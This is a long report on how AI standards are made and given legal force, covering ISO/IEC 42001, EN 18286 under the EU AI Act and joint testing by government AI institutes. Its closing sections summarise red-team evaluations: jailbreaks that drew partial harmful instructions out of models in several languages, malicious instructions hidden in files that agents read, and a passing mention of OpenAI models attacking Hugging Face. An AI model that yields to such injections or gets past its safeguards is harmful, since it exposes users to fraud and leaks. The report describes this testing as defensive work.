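| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text, with no more technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and issue the standard | Up to 6 weeks |

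A committee can skip the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. Otherwise, the votes and comment periods take at least 34 weeks. The committee spends most of the remaining time drafting the standard and answering comments, since it has to respond to every one. If a project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, ISO or IEC cancels it, though the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

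"Consensus" here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection is important enough to count, and they have to try to resolve it, but the objector has no veto. This gives the chair considerable influence before any country votes on the draft.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, took slightly longer to develop than the current limit allows. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page from AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks standards, lists the start date as 26 August 2020, the public draft as 9 November 2022 and publication as 18 December 2023, a total of almost 40 months. The final vote opened on 6 October 2023, so the committee would probably have needed an extension under today's rules.

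OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 came out. The committee could still change the draft, but it had designed the standard before most of the standard's future users had tried a chatbot like ChatGPT.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the usual standards cycle "not fit for purpose for what AI needs" on a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, told the same panel that standards bodies could not afford to "break things" and had to keep working by consensus. Metzger's position makes sense for management standards, since advice to test a system and record the results will not be out of date in three years. Gill's criticism applies more to technical tests, which new models can make obsolete before a committee finishes voting.

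### How a draft passes or fails

Enquiry drafts and final drafts must pass the same two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. The second test includes votes from countries that took no part in writing the standard. Abstentions do not count in either test, nor do negative votes submitted without technical comments.

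Suppose 30 participating members vote on a draft standard for testing chatbots. Twenty-one vote yes and nine vote no, each of the nine giving technical reasons. Four observing members also vote yes.

- Among participating members, 21 of 30 votes are in favour. That is 70%, so the draft passes the first test.
- Among all voters, 9 of 34 votes are against. That is 26.5%, so the draft fails the second.

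The draft fails even though 25 of the 34 countries vote for it. It would have passed with two more yes votes from observers, because nine votes against out of 36 is exactly a quarter, which is allowed. It would also have passed if one of the nine countries voting against had given no technical reasons. That vote would not have counted, leaving eight against out of 33, or about 24%.

After a failed enquiry vote, the chair can put a revised draft to another vote, return it to the committee for comments, or cancel the project. The committee can also try to publish the draft as a technical specification, a less settled document for subjects still under development. A specification needs approval from only two-thirds of participating members, so the same 21-to-nine vote would be enough.

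JTC 1's members applied the two tests in a bitter dispute over Microsoft's format for office documents. They rejected the draft in September 2007. After a meeting to resolve the comments, countries had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against, as Quality Digest reported. Critics accused Microsoft of encouraging its business partners to join national committees before the vote. Companies have no vote in ISO, but they can influence how a country votes.

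### The main standards

The titles of SC 42's documents all sound equally official, but many of them contain nothing that an organisation could comply with.

| Document | Kind | What it does | Requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Vocabulary | Defines terms such as "AI system" and describes who does what in developing and using one | No; it supplies definitions |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Risk guidance | Applies ISO's general advice on risk management to AI | No |
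| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management system | Sets out how an organisation should run its AI work | Yes, for any organisation that uses or provides AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Impact assessment | Explains how to assess a system's effects on people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Rules for auditors | Sets extra rules for firms that certify organisations under 42001 | Yes, for those firms |
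| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | Technical report | Surveys threats to trustworthiness and ways of reducing them | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Technical report | Describes sources of bias and ways of measuring it | No |

The vocabulary matters because the other standards rely on it. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The word "verifiable" is an improvement on the OECD and European lists, but the definition does not specify whose expectations count. A bank, its regulator and a rejected borrower may want different things from the same lending system.

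Under the directives, a technical report cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so SC 42's report on bias gives a company nothing to comply with. Reports are still useful to engineers, and they can inform later documents that do contain requirements or recommendations. In 2024, SC 42 published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, on how to reduce unwanted bias. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, such as one that scores loan applications, but it does not cover chatbots.

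### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's older standards on quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can add AI to its existing procedures. Organisations of any size can use it if they provide or use AI products or services. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements (ISO/IEC, 2023). These requirements would apply to the benefits office and its chatbot roughly as follows.

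| Clause | What the organisation must do | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whom its AI affects and which activities the system covers | The office includes the chatbot and lists claimants among the people affected |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A senior manager answers for the chatbot |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose safeguards and set objectives | Staff identify wrongly discouraging a claimant as a serious risk |
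| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | People who know the housing rules help to test it |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | The office runs the tests and keeps the results |
| 9. Evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and have senior managers review the system | Caseworkers check a sample of answers each month |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | The office fixes the fault and looks for other claimants whom it misled |

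Annex A lists 38 controls, meaning safeguards that an organisation can use to deal with its risks. They fall into nine groups:

- AI policies
- roles and the reporting of concerns
- resources
- impact assessment
- the system's life cycle, from design to monitoring
- data
- information for users and others, including about incidents
- responsible use
- suppliers and customers

Annex B explains how to apply the controls, and takes up about half of the document.

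The organisation chooses which of the 38 controls to adopt. It lists the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability" and explains there why it included or left out each one. The benefits office could reasonably omit some controls on training data if it only uses somebody else's model. It could also add its own controls, such as a rule that a person must confirm any answer that tells a claimant not to apply.

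The standard does not set a maximum error rate or require a particular test. The office might aim for 95% correct answers, reach that goal, and conform to the standard while misleading one person in twenty. An auditor could object if the office had never considered how a wrong answer would affect a claimant, but could not fail it simply for choosing 95% instead of 99%.

This flexibility makes sense because an organisation that uses AI to recommend films should not need the same safeguards as one that uses it to find tumours, and no committee could set suitable numbers for every use. But the flexibility also leaves the hardest judgement to the organisation, as the Seoul commitments do with risk thresholds.

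### What happens in an audit

An organisation can follow the standard without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification firm, since ISO and IEC do not issue certificates. In most countries, a national accreditation body can check that the firm is competent and independent.

The audit has two main stages. Auditors first read the organisation's documents, including its policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability, to see whether it is ready. They then examine how the organisation works in practice by interviewing staff and sampling records. At the benefits office, they might pick one month and ask for the test results, the errors that caseworkers found and proof that somebody corrected them.

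If the auditors find a serious failure, such as skipping a required impact assessment, the organisation has to fix it before it can get a certificate. For smaller faults, a plan to correct them is usually enough. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year and a full one before renewal.

SC 42 published its rules for AI auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Before then, certification firms issued certificates using general rules for auditing management systems. Experience with auditing AI management systems is therefore still limited. ISO has also registered a project for guidance on implementing 42001 and on the skills that professionals in this field need.

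### What a certificate does and does not show

A certificate shows that an outsider examined an organisation's procedures and found evidence that its staff follow them. This is more assurance than the Hiroshima framework provides. Clause 9 also requires internal audits, which most of the companies' safety policies leave out.

But a certificate does not show that a model is safe. If a developer tested whether its new model could help somebody make a pathogen, the auditors would check that it planned the test, recorded the result and acted on it under its own rules. They would not normally repeat the test, and the standard sets no level of danger at which they should refuse a certificate. They might pass a developer that had found a serious risk, documented it well and decided to accept it.

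Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. The standard requires a company to have a policy and review it but does not require a pledge to pause, so certification did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge thirteen months later.

The organisation also chooses what the certificate covers. A company with ten AI products can include only one, or only the department that runs it. The certificate provides no assurance about products outside its scope, so a buyer should ask for the exact scope, the statement of applicability and the name of the body that accredited the certifier.

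The organisation being certified pays the certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient. Accreditation reduces this problem but does not remove it. Certification is most useful to buyers who use it to ask better questions rather than relying on it alone.

### The standards summit in Seoul

ISO, IEC and ITU hold an International AI Standards Summit, which is easy to confuse with the governments' AI summits because both have met in Seoul and New Delhi. The first standards summit was in New Delhi in October 2024, alongside an ITU assembly, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). South Korea's standards agency hosted the second in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025.

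The three organisations used the Seoul meeting to issue a joint statement with four commitments. They would:

1. take account of "socio-technical dimensions", meaning how AI interacts with people, organisations and the environment where they use it;
2. improve their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
3. build a more inclusive community to write and apply AI standards;
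4. work with governments and companies to train people and build expertise.

The first two commitments could change what committees write. A purely technical standard for facial recognition might set a maximum error rate, while a socio-technical one might also cover what happens to a traveller the system wrongly flags. But the statement sets no deadlines, names no standards to revise and provides no money. Its promise to "deepen the understanding" of human rights does not require a committee to change a draft that threatens those rights.

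The participants probably had little influence on the statement's wording. ISO's press release announcing it, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), is timed at 9 a.m. on the first day. The organisers had the text ready before most of the discussion, as also happened in New Delhi the following February.

ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. About 270 from 49 countries attended, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) described the audience as personally invited. The Council of Europe, which sent its deputy secretary general, mentions that civil society, academics and young people also attended. The Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, academics and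 investors, took part too. It hoped to use its new contacts at the governments' summit in New Delhi, according to its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025).

### A database of 870 documents

Companies and governments often struggle to tell which AI standards exist and whether they overlap. In July 2025, ITU, ISO, IEC and several partners launched a shared database with more than 700 entries. The database had more than 870 by June 2026, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. Users can search by industry, so a health ministry can look up work on medical AI from several bodies at once.

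The total includes drafts, national standards, technical reports and guides as well as finished international standards, as the categories in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* show. A large total is also little evidence of quality, and Gill warned at the launch that some standards might overlap or be unsuitable. The database makes duplication easier to notice, but the contributing bodies still have to agree on which of them should stop duplicate work.

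### Who can read the standards

IEC (2023) sells ISO/IEC 42001 as a 51-page document in English. Since it relies on the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, a careful reader needs at least two documents, and more to follow the guidance on risk and impact assessment. Buying them is a minor expense for a large company but a bigger obstacle for a student, a small charity or a claimant who wants to know what a certified office was supposed to do.

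The British public could read the draft for free. BSI opened it for comments until 2 January 2023, and anyone with a free account could take part. But people had to pay to read the final version and see whether their comments had changed it.

Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work. This is a fair point, because without that income they would depend more on governments or large companies. But ITU offers most of its standards free, NIST relies on public money, and IEEE gives away several of its standards on AI ethics.

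### Who takes part

Sung Hwan Cho, ISO's president, said in July 2025 that SC 42 had more than 60 members, over a third of them developing countries, and offered this as evidence of inclusion. That is an improvement on the 47 members it had in 2020, but about 100 of ISO's 170 national members are still not on the committee. By comparison, developing countries make up well over half of the world's states.

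Membership does not guarantee influence either. Every country has one vote, a principle Metzger stressed, but experts settle most of the wording in working groups long before the vote. A country that sends 30 engineers will write far more of the text than one that sends a single official. Employers usually pay for their experts' time and travel, which favours countries with large technology companies.

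Under the 2026 directives, organisers of in-person meetings should offer remote participation where they can, and organisers of online meetings should avoid times that fall between midnight and 5 a.m. for participants. ISO also runs training programmes for developing countries. These measures make it easier to attend, but a small standards body still needs someone with the time and expertise to read hundreds of pages of drafts.

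China treats standards as part of state policy, and its 2021 national standardisation plan called for a larger role in ISO, IEC and ITU. China also hosted SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in 2018. The United States mostly leaves standards to industry, with ANSI as co-ordinator. American officials have become more suspicious of some international bodies, and the AI Action Plan criticised Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

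Neither country can pass a standard alone, and both have reasons to stay involved. Companies can sell their products abroad more easily if foreign customers use standards that those products fit. The United States has also worked with allies. ANSI's *Sixth US-Korea Standards Forum Advances Bilateral Cooperation* (2026) reports that American and Korean experts discussed SC 42's work at a joint forum in August 2026. Poorer countries that import AI have at least as much at stake, but they have fewer experts to send and fewer exporters to pay for them.

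Civil society groups mainly take part as "liaison" organisations. ISO lists 29 liaisons with SC 42, but only three clearly exist to represent consumers, workers or non-profit groups: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Most of the others are industry associations, standards bodies or international organisations.

Committees must treat comments from liaisons in the same way as those from national bodies, and the consumer and trade union groups can also propose new standards. Campaigners can also join a national committee and try to influence its vote. But liaisons cannot vote. If Consumers International refused to support a draft, the committee would not have to treat this as sustained opposition, and the national bodies could still approve the draft.

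## How do voluntary standards acquire legal force?

A voluntary standard acquires legal force when someone with legal power over a company relies on it. A customer can write it into a contract, a judge can use it to decide whether a company was careful, and a legislature can reward companies that follow it. The EU has gone furthest. Since October 2026, a company that follows one particular AI standard has had a legal presumption in its favour under the AI Act.

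### Contracts, insurance and reasonable care

A government office that buys AI software can require bidders to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. Companies may still ignore the standard, but they will probably lose the contract. If the winning bidder later lets its certificate lapse, it breaks the contract and the office can seek a remedy. Under EU procurement law, however, public buyers who name a standard generally have to accept equivalent solutions.

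Insurers can require companies to follow a standard as a condition of cover, or charge less to those that do. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Insurers have a much shorter history of AI claims, so they cannot yet tell which AI standards reduce losses.

Courts can consider voluntary standards in negligence cases, where the injured person usually has to show that the company did not take reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most of the industry did not supply them either. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too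 slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer could therefore still lose a case after following a standard that left out an obvious test. If it had ignored the standard, it would have to explain why.

### Presumption of conformity

The EU's method is more systematic. Since 1985, its legislators have put broad "essential requirements" into many product laws and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help the police.

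In May 2023, the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. Their members are Europe's national standards organisations. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards.

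The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials had registered as observers in JTC 21. It said they explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them or vote. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

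When a draft is ready, national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. The Commission then assesses the finished standard. For example, the requirements must be clear enough to leave no arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's title and number in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

This citation creates the presumption of conformity. Suppose a company sells software that decides who qualifies for housing benefit, a high-risk use under the Act. Without a cited standard, the company has to work out what the law's general wording requires and persuade an inspector that it has complied. If it follows a cited standard, the inspector presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and needs evidence to show otherwise. An annex shows how far the presumption extends by matching the standard's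 clauses to the articles of the Act.

A company can still use a method other than the standard and prove that it complies. For some biometric systems, though, a provider may check its own system only if it applies harmonised standards or their official substitute. Otherwise, an outside body must check it. A small firm with few lawyers will probably treat a cited standard as compulsory.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write common specifications as an official substitute if the standards are late, do not meet its request or fail to deal properly with fundamental rights. These give companies the same presumption of conformity as the standards would. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use this power but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, but guidance does not give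 companies that presumption.

### EN 18286, the first AI standard to complete the process

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what they sell. The quality management standard began as prEN 18286, a draft from a JTC 21 working group led by Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

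| Step | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| Commission's first request | May 2023 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Final vote closed | 11 June 2026 |
| Publication announced | 30 July 2026 |
| Citation took effect | 14 October 2026 |
| Article 17 duty begins for uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates and adds that 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the national bodies. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of legal effect. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

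Under EN 18286, the supplier of the housing benefit software would gain a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for its data, the system's accuracy or how staff oversee it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says, "This standard changes everything." Other standards cover those subjects, and JTC 21 was much further behind with some of them. For instance, CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment only in May 2026.

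Companies outside the EU can use EN 18286 too. The British standards body, BSI, publishes the same text as BS EN 18286:2026. A British supplier that follows the standard gets no presumption of conformity under British law, but can rely on the standard when selling to customers in the EU.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, which companies were already using, and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, although citing it could have saved the EU time. The Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the definition of risk and the purpose of the management system.

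ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and under ISO/IEC 42001 each organisation sets its own objectives for AI. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose the housing benefit software wrongly refuses one claimant in fifty, and few of them complain. This may be a small risk to the supplier's reputation and sales, even though a claimant may lose her home as a result.

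ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on people but lets each organisation decide how much weight to give them. Under the Act, the management system exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the supplier's objectives are.

The European draft followed this approach. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the draft defined "quality" by legal compliance and the protection of health, safety and rights instead of by customer satisfaction. This matters in the housing example because the supplier's customer is the benefits office, which might be satisfied with software that refuses too many people.

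A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures and records, but its certificate does not create a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

### The World Trade Organization's rule

International standards can also affect what governments may put in their laws. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. A regulation that follows international standards and pursues an objective listed in the agreement, such as health or safety, is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

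In 2002, Peru used an international food standard to defeat an EU regulation at the WTO. The EU allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", while the standard let sellers use the name for other species, including Peru's, if they added a description. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on the standard.

An exporter might use the same argument against the EU's decision on ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would presumably answer that a standard built around each organisation's objectives is an inappropriate way to protect the public. That answer seems fairly good, because the agreement names human health and safety as legitimate objectives. The agreement does not name fundamental rights, but its list of objectives is not exhaustive.

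It is unclear how much of the AI industry the rule covers. The agreement applies to goods, so it clearly covers a medical scanner that contains AI, but an online chatbot may count as a service. Enforcement is weak because the WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019. The rule probably matters more when governments draft laws than in litigation. A country's AI law is harder to challenge under the agreement if it is based on ISO and IEC standards, and this gives the countries that write those standards some influence over other countries' laws.

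### Late standards and a later law

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged them to act.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's standards work adopted two exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a separate final vote, and a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts.

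These measures save months, but a smaller drafting group gives other members less influence over the text. Skipping the final vote also removes national bodies' last chance to reject changes made after the public enquiry, although EN 18286 did have a final vote.

Despite these measures, the law's high-risk duties were postponed. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Legislators gave the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

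The 16-month postponement will affect some products for more than 16 months. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Except for systems for public authorities, which have a separate deadline, this gives companies a reason to launch before the duties begin and then avoid major changes, even if a redesign would make the system safer.

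The amending law also asks the Commission to request more standards for products covered by both the AI Act and another product law. Legislators want these standards to reduce duplicate testing and paperwork. The plan is sensible, but it gives more work to the standards organisations whose delays helped cause the postponement.

### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying in Brussels, objects to delegating public policy on AI to a private body. Its researcher Bram Vranken called this "deeply problematic", according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. He argued that standards were being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

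Vranken is right that AI standards differ from older product standards. Engineers can test how much weight a lift cable holds. They can also measure whether a hiring system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but they cannot determine by testing how large a gap the law should tolerate. That is a political choice, which a standards committee either makes itself by writing a number into the standard or leaves to companies by omitting one.

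The makeup of JTC 21 is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched that March, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts are unlikely to both be right if they used the same definitions. They may differ because some consultants described themselves as independent. It is also unclear how many experts answered the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the member list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information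 from meetings. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission had called transparency a "key principle" of standardisation.

Consumers and workers have representatives in JTC 21. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, has experts in all the working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000, amounts that a large technology company can easily outspend. These grants have to cover their standards work on every subject, not just AI.

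### Free access to the law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' position. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about defective building stone in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. On 5 March 2024, it ruled in favour of two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

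A claimant who wants to know what the housing software's supplier should have done can therefore now ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286. Her claim to a copy was weaker before the standard was cited. During its own public enquiry, the German standards body DIN was selling copies of the draft from €149.80 (DIN, 2026).

The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or lists of participants because none of these has legal effect, and that publishing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman accepts that the Court ruled only on finished standards, but points out that the Court took no position on the other documents. On 27 November 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission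 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force the Commission to comply.

### Expertise and the final say

The Commission's main defence is that legislators need technical help to turn a word such as "robustness" into a test. Few members of a parliament have the knowledge to do this, and many of the people who have it work for AI companies. Those companies will also have to use the standards, and a committee without them might write requirements that nobody could meet.

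The Commission also says that public institutions keep control. Elected legislators wrote the requirements in the Act, and the Commission decides whether a standard satisfies them. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission has some control over standards, but it says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and meets the legal requirements. It can refuse to cite a poor standard, but companies might then have nothing to follow when their duties begin. The later a standard arrives, the harder it is to refuse. Common specifications would give the Commission more bargaining power if it were willing to write them.

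The need for expertise justifies including industry, but it does not justify hiding who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. The Commission is probably right about conflict-of-interest rules, but a public list of participants and their employers would not exclude anyone.

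### How Texas uses a standard

Texas gives companies a narrower legal benefit for following standards. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would plausibly qualify as such a framework.

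NIST had already published its profile, so Texas did not have to wait for a committee. Because the law also lets companies choose between frameworks, no single private body controls access to the defence. But Texas legislators did not check whether every qualifying framework protects people well, which the Commission is supposed to do before it cites a standard.

The Texas law also refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile. If the federal government changes the profile, the conditions for the defence change in Texas without a vote there. The EU cites a particular edition, EN 18286:2026, so the Commission has to make a new decision before a revised edition can have the same legal effect.

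## Can standards and joint testing keep up with frontier models?

Formal standards cannot keep up with the fastest-changing parts of the problem, and joint testing has so far only partly made up for this. Two months after GPT-4's release, the European Commission requested the standard that became EN 18286. It was published 38 months later, in the same month that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. EN 18286 covers only management procedures. A test of how well a model can break into computers, developed on that schedule, would have been out of date long before it was published.

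Standards bodies also have few agreed measurements to put into a standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating frontier models as "not fully mature". It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Some developers have warned that their own tests could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, because a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model has shown only that those attempts failed.

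*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, argues that even countries with very different AI laws now recognise this problem.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments' main joint effort to improve testing is a network that leaders proposed in Seoul in May 2024. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU launched it in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Seoul text but did not join as separate members. The network does not include China, the main country outside the United States that builds very capable models.

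The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) said the members would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions". Their emphasis then changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

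In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the members' priorities and links good measurement with public trust and the adoption of AI.

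The new name describes what the members had mostly been doing already, since their joint tests had always been about methods. But it also implies a narrower ambition, because an institute can measure a danger without proposing what to do about it. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* even credits CAISI with founding it.

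### One model, three scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results. The institutes used public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the American institute added one for multilingual ability. None of these tests concerned dangerous capabilities. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so they accepted that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

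| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing code and reading the model's answers together, they found two causes. Their software picked out the final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write.

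The differences in the reading comprehension results came from deliberate choices. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. Both approaches are defensible, since basic instructions show what a casual user might get and improved ones show what a determined user might get.

The choice would matter a great deal for a risk threshold, though. If governments had set a limit of 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the three institutes had obtained these reading scores on it, the same model would have exceeded the limit in Washington but not in London or Singapore.

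### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more open models, in ten languages from English to Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements.

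The safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though generally within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they avoided blunt refusals, which would sound impolite. A grader that looked only for a warning or a blunt refusal could misjudge both kinds of answer.

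Most languages had few human reviewers, and the published results come from a single run. Vij and colleagues do not say which model did better, so the exercise is more useful for designing tests than for choosing a model.

### Testing agents

The third exercise was the largest and covered AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because testers have to judge a series of actions instead of one answer. The members published first results in July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

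One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. A third kind was innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

Human reviewers passed one agent on about 46% of tasks on average and the other on about 23%. In the earlier test of chatbots, the best results reached about 99%. The exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe.

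However, the pass rates partly measure incompetence. An agent could fail an innocent task because it could not operate the tools, and in English about 30% of innocent tasks failed this way. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it, and the Canadian reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

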